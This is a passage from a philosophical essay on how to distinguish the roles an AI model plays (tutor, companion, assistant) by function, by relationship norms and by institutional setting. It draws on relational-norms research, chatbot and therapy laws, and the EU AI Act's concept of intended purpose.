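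A function has to be larger than a single move to distinguish one role from another. The researchers describe counselling and motivational interviewing as similar in technique but different in aim. The motivational interviewer wants the seeker to notice the gap between what she does and what she wants. If these are two roles, they differ in what their questions are for. An observer can infer that purpose from a long transcript but not from one reply, which makes the criterion somewhat less attractive.

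### Laws that turn on acts

Lawmakers have good reason to define roles by conduct, since a person could evade a law that only restricted the title "doctor" by practising medicine without using the title. Laws against unauthorised practice therefore reserve certain work, such as treating illness or representing someone else in court, for licensed people. Being open about having no licence is generally no defence.

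The New York State Senate's *S. 7263*, introduced in April 2025, applied this approach to chatbots. The bill prohibited a chatbot's proprietor from letting it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unauthorised practice if a natural person gave it, so the duty depended on what the chatbot did. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) explains that the proprietor was whoever owned, operated or deployed the chatbot, not a developer that only licensed the technology to others.

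Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and professional practice begins. This is the problem of grain again. If a chatbot tells a user that claims of a certain kind expire after two years, that looks like information. If she then mentions that her accident was three years ago and the chatbot says her claim has expired, that looks more like legal advice, though the chatbot has only applied the same rule to her date.

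The amended bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 7263--A* (2025), focuses instead on how a chatbot presents itself. It would forbid an operator to knowingly let a chatbot "impersonate" a real or fictitious member of a licensed profession. The chatbot's conduct still matters, because the bill covers only impersonation that would break the laws on unauthorised practice if a natural person did it. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not remove the operator's liability. The state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and was still pending there in early September.

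Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since 1 August 2025, defines therapy as services that "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health, and lets only licensed professionals provide it to the public. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping, but may not let it engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients.

The Act's examples of therapeutic communication include offering reassurance or empathy to somebody in distress. Taken alone, this would cover the model's reply when the student says she feels hopeless, as well as what a friend would say to her. But the Act also requires that the communication take place "in a clinical or professional setting" and be intended to diagnose, treat or address a mental, emotional or behavioural health concern.

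The exemptions in the Illinois Act depend even less on function. The Act does not apply to peer support, in which people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction offer encouragement, understanding and guidance without clinical intervention. It also exempts religious counselling, provided that religious leaders give it within their religious duties, make it explicitly faith-based and don't present it as therapy. A priest and a psychologist may ask the same grieving man the same questions, but the Act regulates only the psychologist. The Act therefore distinguishes roles partly by the acts performed, and partly by who performs them, where, and under what description.

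### The friend and the doctor

The priest and the psychologist raise the most serious objection to the function criterion. Suppose Anna shows a mole on her arm to her doctor, who tells her to have it tested within the month. That evening she shows it to an old friend who is also a doctor, and he gives her the same advice. Anna's own doctor has to keep a record, follow up the result and tell nobody who isn't involved in her care. The friend doesn't have to keep a record, and if Anna does nothing, he may properly ask her sister to nag her. The two doctors do the same work but have different duties, so the function criterion fails to distinguish their roles.

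Function may distinguish roles better when we look at more of the work. Over a year, Anna's doctor will examine her, order tests and adjust her treatment, while the friend will mostly talk to her about other things. AROMA's role signatures support this, as counsellors and peer supporters both explore and affirm, but in very different proportions. Such patterns take time to form, however, and Anna's doctor owes her confidentiality from the first appointment. A model likewise needs to know what it owes a user when she writes her first message.

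Alternatively, the defender could describe the work more fully, by saying that the doctor is taking charge of Anna's health while the friend is only giving an opinion. This gives the right answer, but "taking charge" is something the doctor has undertaken to do for Anna, and Anna may hold her to it. It isn't another act in the consulting room, like looking at the mole or talking about it, and an auditor can't identify it from a transcript of the advice. A function criterion that includes this undertaking depends on the relationship criterion and loses the advantage that made function appealing.

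Despite the objection, some duties do depend on function, and they apply to anyone who does the task. Anyone who explains a titration should not confuse the two volumes. Anyone who drafts an email to a lecturer should not invent an illness as an excuse, and anyone who tells Anna that a mole is harmless should have grounds for saying so, whether he is her doctor or her friend. Duties about secrets, loyalty and follow-up often don't follow from the task, and those are the duties that the friend and the doctor don't share.

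### The student's conversation at two grains

The function criterion can divide the student's conversation by broad lines of work or by individual moves.

| Turn | Line of work | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Titration problem | Educational help | Explaining |
| 2. Her answer | Educational help | Correcting |
| 3. Feeling hopeless | Emotional support | Sympathising, asking |
| 4. Whether to withdraw | Educational help | Weighing options |
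| 5. Email to lecturer | Writing | Drafting |

At the coarse grain, the model fills three roles in the first five turns, and it returns to educational help after consoling her. Turn 4 counts as the same role as turns 1 and 2 because this version of the coarse grain follows ISCO-08, which puts tuition and educational counselling in one unit group. At the fine grain, the model fills six roles, or five if we assign each reply only one function and choose the dominant one for turn 3.

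AROMA would probably count only two roles. Under its coding rules, explaining, correcting, weighing options and drafting all look like "directing", since each gives the student something new she can use, while the reply in turn 3 is "exploring". These categories look finer than any occupation, but they still merge tutoring with letter-writing because that difference doesn't matter for the purpose they were built for. One set of categories can therefore be finer than another in some respects and coarser in others.

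The model's replies are the same in the consumer app, the university's tutoring service and the companion app, so these counts are the same too, and someone who looks only at the work can't tell the university's tutor from Robin. The prescribed functions differ, however. The university's instructions cover help with course material, so consoling the student goes beyond the assignment there, while in the companion app helping with chemistry does.

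When the student returns the next evening and tells the model that it is the only one she talks to, the number of roles depends on how it replies. If it sympathises and asks a question, as it did in turn 3, it takes on no new role at either grain. Yet this time she has told the model what it has become to her, without asking it for any work.

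## Roles distinguished by the relationship to the person served

The relationship criterion sorts roles by what the two parties must and must not do towards each other, so it correctly separates Anna's doctor from her old friend. It can also take account of turn 6 of the student's conversation, in which she asks for no work. To apply it, we need a way to describe these duties and permissions and a rule for when two sets of them match.

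### The Relational Norms model

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, offer a description that psychologists first developed for relationships between humans. Their Relational Norms model characterises a relationship by four *cooperative functions*, each of which solves a problem that arises when two people deal with each other repeatedly. (A cooperative function is something a relationship is for. It is not the work that one party does, which is what "function" meant in the previous criterion.)

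- *Care.* One person helps the other because she needs it, without expecting a particular benefit in return.
- *Transaction.* Each person gives benefits in exchange for benefits, and both keep track of who owes what.
- *Hierarchy.* One person has authority over the other, and they coordinate in a way that benefits both.
- *Mating.* People find and keep sexual partners, and may raise children with them.

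A kind of relationship can require a cooperative function such as care or mating, forbid it, or leave it open. These requirements and prohibitions can be strong or weak. Parents and young children have strong norms of care and hierarchy and a very strong norm against mating. Close friends should care for each other, but they usually avoid mating and keeping track of what they owe each other. The set of these requirements and prohibitions is the relationship's *relational norm profile*.

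These profiles explain why people judge the same conduct differently in different relationships. People judge a parent harshly if she could easily feed her hungry child and doesn't. They judge a restaurant owner much less harshly for not feeding someone who can't pay, because that relationship is mainly transactional.

A profile describes a pair of people, so a teacher and her student share the same profile even though they have different roles. For example, only the teacher may set the other homework. To identify a role, we therefore need to know both the profile and which side of the relationship the occupant is on.

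The model describes what people in a society expect, and Earp and colleagues say that these expectations may be undesirable. The expectations also vary between societies. Neighbours in a rural Chinese farming community may look after one another without keeping count of favours, while neighbours in a city apartment block may owe each other little. So a norm profile can help to identify a role, but it does not settle everything a person in that role morally ought to do, much as Applbaum argued about the rules of a profession.

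### Measuring the profiles

The main evidence for the model comes from Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*. They first asked 423 people, representative of the US population by age, race and gender, about 20 common relationships. Participants imagined the best possible relationship of each kind and rated how far it should serve each cooperative function, from −100 (definitely should not) to +100 (definitely should). The researchers used an earlier version of the model, which had reciprocity in place of transaction.

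The table gives average ratings for three relationships. The hierarchy figure for romantic partners follows from their published average of 64.6 across the four functions.

| Relationship | Care | Reciprocity | Hierarchy | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss and employee | 7.9 | 29.1 | 84.8 | −92.2 |
| Housemates | 24.9 | 87.3 | −4.5 | −52.4 |
| Romantic partners | 92.4 | 85.0 | −14.1 | 95.1 |

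We can treat each row as a point in a space with four dimensions and use the ordinary formula for distance:

distance = √[(difference in care)² + (difference in reciprocity)² + (difference in hierarchy)² + (difference in mating)²]

The differences between bosses and housemates are about 17, 58, 89 and 40, which gives a distance of about 115 out of a possible 400. Housemates and romantic partners are about 163 apart, nearly all of it due to mating and care, and bosses and romantic partners are about 235 apart.

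Earp and colleagues instead used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, because averages can hide disagreement. Suppose everyone rates hierarchy at 0 for one relationship, while for another half the participants choose −100 and half choose +100. Both averages are 0, even though participants agree about the first relationship and are split on the second. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares the whole distributions of answers by finding the largest gap between their cumulative curves. On its scale from 0 to 1, the distance in this example would be 0.5. The researchers calculated it for each of the four cooperative functions and averaged the results.

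They then grouped the 20 relationships by these distances and found four main clusters. One contained sexual relationships, and another contained relationships of unequal authority, such as teacher and student, boss and employee, and parent and young child. The third contained exchanges between equals, such as customers and sellers, and the fourth contained family and other caring relationships. As in the occupational tree in ISCO-08, the groups at each level don't overlap, but the grouping doesn't determine which level to use. With only four clusters, for example, a teacher, a boss and the mother of a young child all fall in the same one.

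If we instead require profiles to match exactly, almost every relationship has its own. Even mothers and fathers of young children differed slightly in how widely their ratings spread across the four functions (85.3 against 85.2). We could round the ratings, counting anything above 50 as required and anything below −50 as forbidden, but the results would depend on the cutoff. Housemates, rated −52.4 for mating, would have a norm against it with a cutoff of 50 but not with a cutoff of 60.

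### Do the profiles track duties?

However finely it divides relationships, a criterion for finding duties should separate those in which duties differ. Earp and colleagues tested something close to this. Fifteen trained judges rated how far each of 86 everyday actions would weaken or strengthen each of four cooperative functions, setting aside whether the action was wrong. The researchers then selected 12 actions that weaken these functions, three for each. Walking away from someone who is crying, for instance, mainly weakens care. A new group of 1,320 Americans, who had not been told about the cooperative functions, each rated how wrong these actions would be in one of ten relationships.

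The first group's norms predicted the second group's judgements. The researchers report that the norms accounted for 63 per cent of the variance in average wrongness ratings in the main analysis, but that model also included how likely each action was and how specifically it damaged one function. The norms alone explained 30 per cent and the likelihood of the action alone explained 8 per cent, so people were not simply condemning whatever was unusual.

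Relationships with similar norms also tended to produce similar moral judgements. Across the 45 pairs of relationships, the correlation between distance in norms and distance in moral judgements was 0.43. It was 0.69 for mating, 0.50 for care and 0.29 for hierarchy, but −0.10 for reciprocity. These figures reflect *Author Correction* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024), which fixed a number of reporting errors that did not change the conclusions. The reported p-value of 0.003 for the overall correlation probably overstates the evidence, because each relationship appears in nine pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

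Another 85 participants rated how close and how interdependent the two people in each relationship would be. Models based on closeness, interdependence or genetic relatedness each had a marginal R² of 0.44, compared with 0.69 for the model based on norms. This is good evidence that the kind of relationship matters beyond closeness. For example, we owe different things to a boss and a stranger, even if we are close to neither.

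The failure for reciprocity shows that the choice of dimensions can change the result. Earp and colleagues suggest that they had combined two different things under reciprocity. Customers and sellers trade benefit for benefit, while friends respond to each other's needs. The 2025 version of the model has a separate transaction norm, which friends and romantic partners tend to avoid. Housemates and romantic partners have almost identical reciprocity ratings in the table above. Replacing those with invented transaction ratings of 80 for housemates and −50 for partners would raise the distance between the two relationships from 163 to about 208, even though neither relationship had changed.

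Cheng, Popal and colleagues (2025) looked for a common structure in how people think about relationships in *The conceptual structure of human relationships across modern and historical cultures*. Their post *Mapping Human Relationships* lists the five dimensions they found: formality, activeness, valence, exchange and equality. They also found three broad categories: hostile, private and public. Formality would help distinguish Anna's doctor from her friend, but the Relational Norms model has no such dimension.

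The anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed four basic models of relationships: communal sharing, authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing. However, *Relational models theory* reports that in earlier analyses, answers to the questionnaire built to measure these models fitted the four-part scheme poorly. *Are friends electric?* applies an older scheme to robots. That scheme came from ratings of 25 typical role relations and also has four dimensions, including intense versus superficial and formal versus informal. The two schemes overlap a good deal, which suggests they measure something real, but they differ too much to give a single list of relationships.

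A more serious problem is that two relationships can have nearly the same profile and very different duties. Suppose people gave these ratings, which are invented:

| Relationship | Care | Transaction | Hierarchy | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor and pupil | 50 | 30 | 60 | −95 |
| Counsellor and client | 60 | 40 | 40 | −95 |

The distance between tutor and counsellor is about 24, roughly a fifth of the distance between bosses and housemates. Yet a tutor may tell whoever pays for the lessons how the pupil is doing, while a counsellor may not share such information about a client, and none of the four numbers measures confidentiality. Mating helps distinguish relationships in general, but it is of very little use for distinguishing professions because most professional relationships forbid sex.

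This is an objection to using the four ratings as a complete definition of a relationship, but not to the criterion itself, which covers everything the parties must and must not do. We can add confidentiality, loyalty and follow-up to the list, but we have no comparable measurements for them, and a longer list gives two judges more to disagree about. They might disagree about the existing list too. In the 2021 ratings, the standard deviation averaged 32 for mating and 38 for care, but 54 for hierarchy, which matters more for telling a tutor from a friend.

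### Counting roles in a network

Network sociologists can look for roles without asking anybody about norms. They represent people as points and relationships as ties between the points, then look for people in matching positions. Under *structural equivalence*, two positions match if they have the same ties to the same others. Two teachers who share all their pupils and the same head teacher would match, but teachers in different schools would not. Under *regular equivalence*, two positions match if they have the same ties to equivalent others. Teachers in different schools can then match, because each teaches pupils and answers to a head.

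The second definition uses equivalence to define equivalence, but it avoids circularity by testing a whole division of people into groups at once. A division passes if members of the same group all have ties to the same groups, though not necessarily to the same people. Several divisions may pass, and a common choice is the coarsest, which has the fewest groups.

Suppose one AI model serves *n* users. If we represent the model by a single point, we have nothing to compare it with, so we split it into one point per conversation, m₁ to mₙ, and tie each point only to its own user, u₁ to uₙ. The ties are unlabeled, so they show only that a conversation exists.

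m₁ is tied only to u₁, and m₂ only to u₂. Since u₁ and u₂ are different people, m₁ and m₂ are not structurally equivalent, and the same goes for any other two. The model therefore has *n* roles, one per user. If the first user opens a second conversation, its point is also tied only to u₁, so it is structurally equivalent to m₁ and adds no role. By this definition, the model has the same role toward her even if it tutors her in one conversation and consoles her in another.

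Under regular equivalence, we can put every point, users included, into one group, because each point has a tie to some member of the group. No division could be coarser, and it gives the model the same role as the people it serves. We can separate the users by adding an arrow to each tie, pointing from the one who serves to the one who is served, but all the conversations still share a single role.

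Many finer divisions also pass. If each user has one conversation, we can group the conversations however we like and group the users to match, so that each conversation in a group has a tie to a user in the corresponding group. A thousand conversations could therefore be divided into two roles or nine hundred, and unlabelled ties give no reason to prefer either number.

Labeling the ties makes the result more plausible. Suppose the model only tutors Ada and Ben, only consoles Cleo, and both tutors and consoles Dev. If we label each tie as tutoring, consoling, or both, and keep the arrows, the coarsest regular division has three roles: tutor, consoler, and a combined role for the conversation with Dev. Structural equivalence still gives four roles.

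But we counted three roles because we had already decided that tutoring and consoling were different ties. If we had labelled both "helping", we would have counted one. *A Generic Model of Dyadic Social Relationships* describes relationships by what each party does to the other, such as giving money or giving goods, and by whether they can swap parts. The second feature is useful because friends can take turns consoling each other, while a student can't take turns with her tutor. But somebody still has to decide how broadly to define each kind of action, a problem the function criterion also has.

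Labeling the ties with norm profiles instead would be an improvement if we could find out the norms before naming the relationship. But participants in the 2021 study rated relationships that already had names, such as "teacher and student". To classify an unfamiliar relationship with an AI model, we would have to describe how the parties deal with each other, without naming their roles, and ask what each may do.

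Part of the difficulty is that each conversation with the model has only one tie. A human tutor deals with a school, parents and examiners as well as pupils, as Merton's idea of a role set would lead us to expect, and these ties help distinguish her position from others. Adding the provider, with ties to every conversation and every user, would not change the counts. The first rule would still give one role per user, and the second would still give one role for all the conversations. The provider matters instead because of what it can do to the relationship.

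### Who else is in the relationship

Earp and colleagues call relationships with commercial AI systems *layered* because a user deals with the model and also has a commercial relationship with the company that controls it. They compare this to a patient whose doctor works alongside an insurance company with its own interests, and to a family that employs a nanny. The nanny cares for the child without expecting anything from the child in return, but only within the limits of her contract with the parents.

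Parents who have to let a nanny go will normally try to prepare the child for it, because they care about the child for the child's own sake. The comparison with the nanny fails at this important point, because a company has no comparable reason to care about a user unless it expects to profit from doing so.

After the company behind the companion app Replika updated its software, the app's characters stopped responding to sexual advances, and some users said the change had hurt them. In the terms of the Relational Norms model, the company had removed the mating norm and left the care norm. By the relationship criterion, it had therefore changed the characters' roles, although users might still have seen the same name and face.

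A defender of the criterion can reply that the company legitimately changed the role, because it changed how the characters behaved and not just their names. I think that is right, but the company's power to change the role doesn't cancel its existing obligations to people it encouraged to become attached, just as an employer who abolishes a nanny's post still has to consider how the child will feel.

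### Can a model be a party to a relationship?

The Replika case depends on a model being able to take part in a relationship of care. Earp and colleagues assume that present and near-future AI systems have no feelings or welfare, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree. On that assumption, a user can't neglect a model as she might a friend, and she can't repay it, though she can pay the company.

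This leaves the user's side of the norm profile mostly empty. That is not a serious problem here, because we want to know what the model owes the user, and duties can run in one direction, as they do from parents to a newborn. We can therefore state the criterion for AI using only what the model must, may and must not do for the person it serves.

The difference between a friend and a paid carer is harder to preserve. A nurse may attend to a patient as closely as a friend would, but she does so as part of her job and would probably stop if she were no longer paid. A friend helps out of concern for the person. A model's attentiveness depends on how its developers have programmed it and often on a subscription, so by this test no commercial system is a friend. Robin would be closer to a hired companion, and it may be better to base Robin's norms on those of paid companions than on those of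 friends, whose relationship Robin imitates.

Confucian role ethics treats roles as relationships that people live out with particular others. Earp and colleagues describe the tradition as centred on five relationships: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, friend and friend, and ruler and subject. It treats felt emotion (*qing*) and authentic human connection (*ren*) as essential. If a role is such a relationship, a model that lacks both emotion and connection doesn't fill the role of friend at all. Earp and colleagues read the tradition as recommending caution about entering relationships with AI.

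Unlike a table of permissions, this reading includes the expectation that a friend feels something. But it gives little help with the university's tutor, which has duties to the student whether or not we count it as party to a relationship. The five relationships also don't include the one between a customer and a company.

A related idea need not require feeling. *Beyond Authoritarian Personality* describes the psychologist Hwang's model of favours, in which a person who is asked for something first considers "What is the relationship between us?" She then applies different rules depending on whether the tie is mainly one of affection, mainly a means to an end, or a mixture. This fits the relationship criterion, because the rules of giving depend on the relationship. The approach is difficult for an AI model because the other party may answer the question differently.

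### When the parties disagree

Companies sell some systems as assistants and others as companions, but people don't always use them that way. For *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, and interviewed 30 people. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT about their feelings. Participants also formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. All participants had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, so the study shows that the roles overlap but not how often they do among ordinary users. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that around a fifth of ChatGPT users treat it as a social and emotional companion and around a tenth of Replika users use it for practical purposes. The overlap also makes it harder to define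 which systems laws on companion chatbots should cover.

The Relational Norms model's ratings concern general social standards. If they depended on the parties' private views, the model would be unusable as a criterion for telling roles apart. When a patient falls in love with her therapist, for example, he doesn't become her lover. He is still her therapist, but he now has to handle her feelings responsibly.

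A therapist can't change the relationship with a client just by privately deciding to. The relationship depends on what the two have said and done, including what one has led the other to rely on. With an AI model, most of the evidence for this is available in the company's advertising, the model's promises, the user's replies, and any record the system keeps of the user.

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code and instructions of 12 open-source projects, including four companion systems and four assistants. Both kinds could store memories, wake on a timer and contact the user first. But the companions more often stored the model's guesses about the user and the relationship, and treated the relationship as a reason to get in touch. The assistants used the same features to keep track of tasks. The researchers read the code but did not run it, so we don't know how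 often these differences appeared in conversation. Still, an auditor could use them to tell apart two systems that sound alike.

A model that keeps no memory between conversations still has the duties of the relationship it is in, but the lack of memory limits which relationships it can honestly offer. A doctor at a walk-in clinic owes a patient confidentiality at every visit, even if she doesn't remember him. Without memory or notes, though, she can't follow up on what he told her last time, and she shouldn't let him think that she will.

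### One relationship or several in the student's conversation?

In the university's service, the model is the student's teacher throughout the first five turns, even when the task changes. It therefore fills one role by relationship, compared with three by function at the coarse grain.

Turn 3 is the most likely exception, because the student says that she feels hopeless. Earp and colleagues discuss a similar message, in which a user tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot declines to discuss his personal life and suggests that he look for help elsewhere. They think this reply would be inappropriate from a mental health screener in a wellness app, but might be appropriate from a maths tutor. They also suggest that a tutoring system could offer limited emotional support as long as it doesn't become a friend.

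The sympathetic reply in turn 3 is within those limits. A good teacher would also ask how long the student had been feeling this way, and asking wouldn't make her a counsellor. Offering regular sessions about the student's mood and promising to keep them secret from the university would change the relationship, because the model would be taking on new obligations.

In the companion app, the company has offered the student somebody to talk to. Sympathy is central to that relationship, though a friendly companion might also help with titration. Turns 1 to 5 again involve only one role, but it differs from the one at the university. The relationship criterion therefore distinguishes Robin from the course tutor, which the function criterion couldn't do when applied only to their work.

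The next evening, the student says that the model is the only one she talks to. The model is still the university's tutor and not her friend, just as the therapist was still a therapist after her patient's declaration. But the student may be isolated, and may be relying on the tutor for more than chemistry. It could respond warmly and ask who else she might talk to while remaining her tutor. If it said it would always be there for her, it would be accepting the role of a friend, even though the kind of work it did hadn't changed.

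Robin is in a different position because the company invited the student's reliance. That reliance makes Robin's existing duties weightier but doesn't give it a new role. Earp and colleagues describe a dilemma for systems like this. Robin could remind her that its attention depends on programming and payment, but she may be hurt to learn that it doesn't really care about her. If it says nothing, she may trust it with more than she should.

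In the consumer app, the company offers an assistant for whatever the user needs, which could include a tutor, a confidant or neither. The student's message might be an attempt to turn an assistant into a friend, or she might have thought of the model as a friend since the first evening. Two careful judges who read the whole transcript could disagree about this, and the company's description is consistent with either reading.

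## Roles distinguished by institutional setting

Under the institutional criterion, a role is a position in an institution, and two roles differ if different institutions define them or if one institution defines them by different rules. Anna's doctor and her old friend give her the same advice about the mole, but they have different roles because only the doctor is acting for a clinic. Two judges can usually find out what positions a university has created, even though they may disagree about what a student and a model have become to each other.

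### How institutions shape duties

Michael Hardimon's "Role Obligations" (1994) puts institutions at the centre of the ethics of roles. It defines a role obligation as a moral requirement attached to an institutional role. The role's function determines what the requirement is, and the role itself gives the requirement its force. These roles can be political (citizen), familial (sister) or occupational (bus driver). A bus driver must keep to her route because her job is to carry passengers along it, and the requirement binds her because she holds that job. Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, quotes Hardimon's definition but disputes his wider account.

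So the institutional account also relies on function, but on the function the institution gave the position, whether or not the occupant performs it. A driver who spends her shift asleep at the depot is still the driver. The criterion therefore identifies prescribed roles well but enacted ones poorly. It would count Tessa as a companion throughout, whatever the chatbot did.

Hardimon argued against what he called the standard view, which holds that people acquire role obligations by signing up for a role, and that roles nobody signs up for, such as sister, create doubtful obligations or none. Simmons replies that a version of the standard view is true. Their dispute is about why roles bind people, and both sides can accept that the institution determines which role someone is in. The dispute still matters for AI because a model doesn't sign up for its roles. If role obligations require consent,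 the student has to look for the party that did consent, which is the university or the company.

Hardimon didn't think a person could learn everything she ought to do from her role. According to his paper's summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he rejected the doctrine that role obligations are both comprehensive and transparent.

In *Morality and Role Obligations*, Moreau uses "institution" broadly to mean any set of practices or customs that puts people in publicly recognised positions and so lets them stand in certain relationships. An institution need not have written rules. Armies and universities are institutions in this sense, and so are the family and the custom of receiving guests.

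Some institutions specify how people should fulfil a duty they already had. A student whose professor has written her recommendation letters ought to show gratitude, but the university's customs determine how. Moreau thinks a moderately priced bottle of wine would be appropriate, while vintage champagne would threaten the professor's impartiality and perfume would ignore the professional distance between them.

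In other cases an institution creates a duty that nobody had before. Moreau's example is a commanding officer who alone knows the details of the mission and whose soldiers have to obey her. The army has given her power over people who depend on her, so she owes them more care than one stranger owes another. She can't pass this duty to an observer who is better placed to protect them. If she decides that the war is unjust and stops fighting, she still has to guide them to safety and explain herself. She has the duty even if the army is unjust or badly organised, because it comes from the position the army has put her and them in.

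Moreau argues that some duties are so central to a role that a person can't deny having them and keep the role. When King Lear refuses Cordelia her share of the kingdom, he also denies that she is his daughter. We can therefore find the limits of a role by asking which duties a person could disown while still claiming to hold it. A tutor could refuse to write reference letters and remain a tutor, but she could hardly refuse to correct mistakes.

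Moreau also notes that some of the duties people carry out in a role don't come from that role. If a fire breaks out in a library, a professor may think of herself as helping her student to the exit, but she would have had to help a stranger too.

### Roles that nobody created

In some blocks of flats, one resident ends up keeping everybody's spare keys. After a few years the neighbours expect her to be reachable and complain if she goes away without leaving the keys with someone, and she accepts that the complaint is fair. She seems to have a role with duties, although no landlord appointed her and no organisation defines the role.

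A practice-based account of roles starts from cases like this. It borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who explained social rules by how people behave and by their attitude to that behaviour. On this account, a role exists when its occupants generally behave in a certain way, people widely treat that pattern as a standard and criticise departures from it, and the occupants accept that the standard applies to them. The role needs no further basis, such as an organisation's charter or a theory of what the ideal key-keeper would do.

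Part of the disagreement with the institutional view is about what the word "institution" means. Moreau would probably count the key-keeping arrangement as a small institution, since it puts a person in a recognised position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* uses the word more strictly, separating institutions from simpler things such as conventions and roles. It concentrates on organisations with a structure of roles, each defined by tasks and by rules for performing them. Those roles depend on one another, so one person often can't do her job unless others do theirs.

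If "institution" is used in the broad sense, friendship is an institution, as Moreau says, and "friend" and "doctor" are both positions defined by what the people in the relationship may expect of each other. The institutional criterion then distinguishes roles in much the same way as the relationship criterion. In the strict sense, the two criteria remain distinct, but friends and key-keepers have no roles at all, even though we can plainly fail as friends.

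Practice is also an unreliable standard. Warp, Weft, and Way's *Role Ethics and Criticism*, a discussion of Confucian ethics, considers the simple view that people should behave as others in their role do. In a society where most parents are bad, following this advice would make a new parent worse. Similarly, if most companion apps flattered their users and users came to expect it, flattery would become part of the role. A defender could reply that we can learn from practice what a role is without settling whether anyone should play it, as Applbaum held about the executioner. That reply is fair, but it also means that conduct isn't justified just because it is settled practice.

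AI models pose a further problem because people have not settled on how to use them. Manoli and colleagues found that people use the same chatbot in different ways. Users therefore don't share one pattern of expectations.

### Contexts in place of roles

Two theories try to find the right norms by identifying the context instead of the role. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed the first, *contextual integrity*, most fully in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She holds that social life consists of spheres such as health care, education and the family, each with its own purposes and its own norms about information. To judge whether a flow of information is appropriate, we specify the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist in confidence, but sending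 it to the patient's employer breaks the norms of health care.

In turn 3, for example, the student writes that she has not slept and feels hopeless. If the context is education, a tutor might properly mention the message to the university's support staff. If it is health care, the message should probably stay with whoever received it unless she agrees to share it or is in danger. The theory shows what depends on the context, but it has no rule for where education ends and health care begins. Nissenbaum describes contexts by their typical activities, roles, norms and purposes, and allows them to nest and overlap. Because roles help define the context, we can't always identify the context first and then infer the role from it.

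The purposes of education and health help somewhat in classifying the student's message. It matters to education because a sleepless student learns badly, and to health because sleeplessness is itself a health problem. The message therefore belongs to both spheres, but that doesn't settle whether the model may repeat what she wrote.

Joel Leibo and colleagues, in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), explain how people work out what is appropriate in a situation. On their account, a person in effect asks, "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" and answers by completing a pattern learned from experience. Other people's approval and disapproval reinforce these patterns. AI systems face the same variety of situations. For example, a comedy-writing assistant may say things that a customer-service agent may not.

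This theory doesn't need sharp boundaries, because a situation can gradually become less like one pattern and more like another. It plausibly explains how people sense that a conversation has changed. But as a criterion for telling roles apart, "a situation like this one" has the same defect as the similarity rule that grouped tutors with coaches and coaches with counsellors. One could use the theory to say that a context ends where people start to disapprove of conduct they had accepted a moment earlier, but an observer could locate that boundary only after somebody had crossed it.

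### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Law can fix boundaries in advance by having someone write down what a system is for. The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on this method. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an AI system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for it is what the provider has stated in the instructions, the advertising and sales materials, and the technical documentation. ("Provider" in the Act means roughly whoever answers for a system on the market, which may be a different company from the one that made the underlying model.)

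The Act attaches heavier duties to some purposes. Its Annex III lists uses that make a system *high-risk*, and the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page includes systems intended to determine admission to educational institutions. As adopted in 2024, the list also covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes. A listed system is not always high-risk, because Article 6(3), which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, contains an exception.

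A change of purpose can therefore change who has which legal duties. Suppose a university pays for a general-purpose AI system that its provider offers for drafting and research, and the admissions office starts using it to rank applicants. The provider did not intend this use, which is on the list of high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that modifies the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate by supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk.

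A lawyer quoted in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb", because companies might become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. The admissions office can become one without an engineer changing the model, just by asking it a new kind of question and acting on the answers.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the definition of intended purpose or the rule about changing that purpose. It expands the original provider's duty to cooperate by adding the items about known failure modes and access for testing. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* notes that the duties for uses listed in Annex III will now apply from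 2 December 2027.

Intended purpose distinguishes roles on good evidence, because an auditor can collect the documents. The Act also supplies a reason for how finely to divide them, which is the risk of each use. If the university turned its drafting assistant into a recipe finder, it would change the purpose but take on no provider's duties under Article 25, because finding recipes is not high-risk. For the same reason, the Act does not mark most of the boundaries in the student's conversation. A model can go from explaining to consoling to drafting without crossing the lines the Act draws around certain risky uses.

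The method works less well for general-purpose systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a European think tank on regulation, observes that their intended purpose is harder to identify. If a provider sells a system for whatever the user needs, it is unclear what would count as modifying that purpose. Taken literally, the purpose already includes ranking applicants, so the provider may have been offering a high-risk system all along. A provider that wants to avoid this has a strong reason to list excluded uses, and each exclusion creates a new boundary.

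### When the party that defines the role benefits from it

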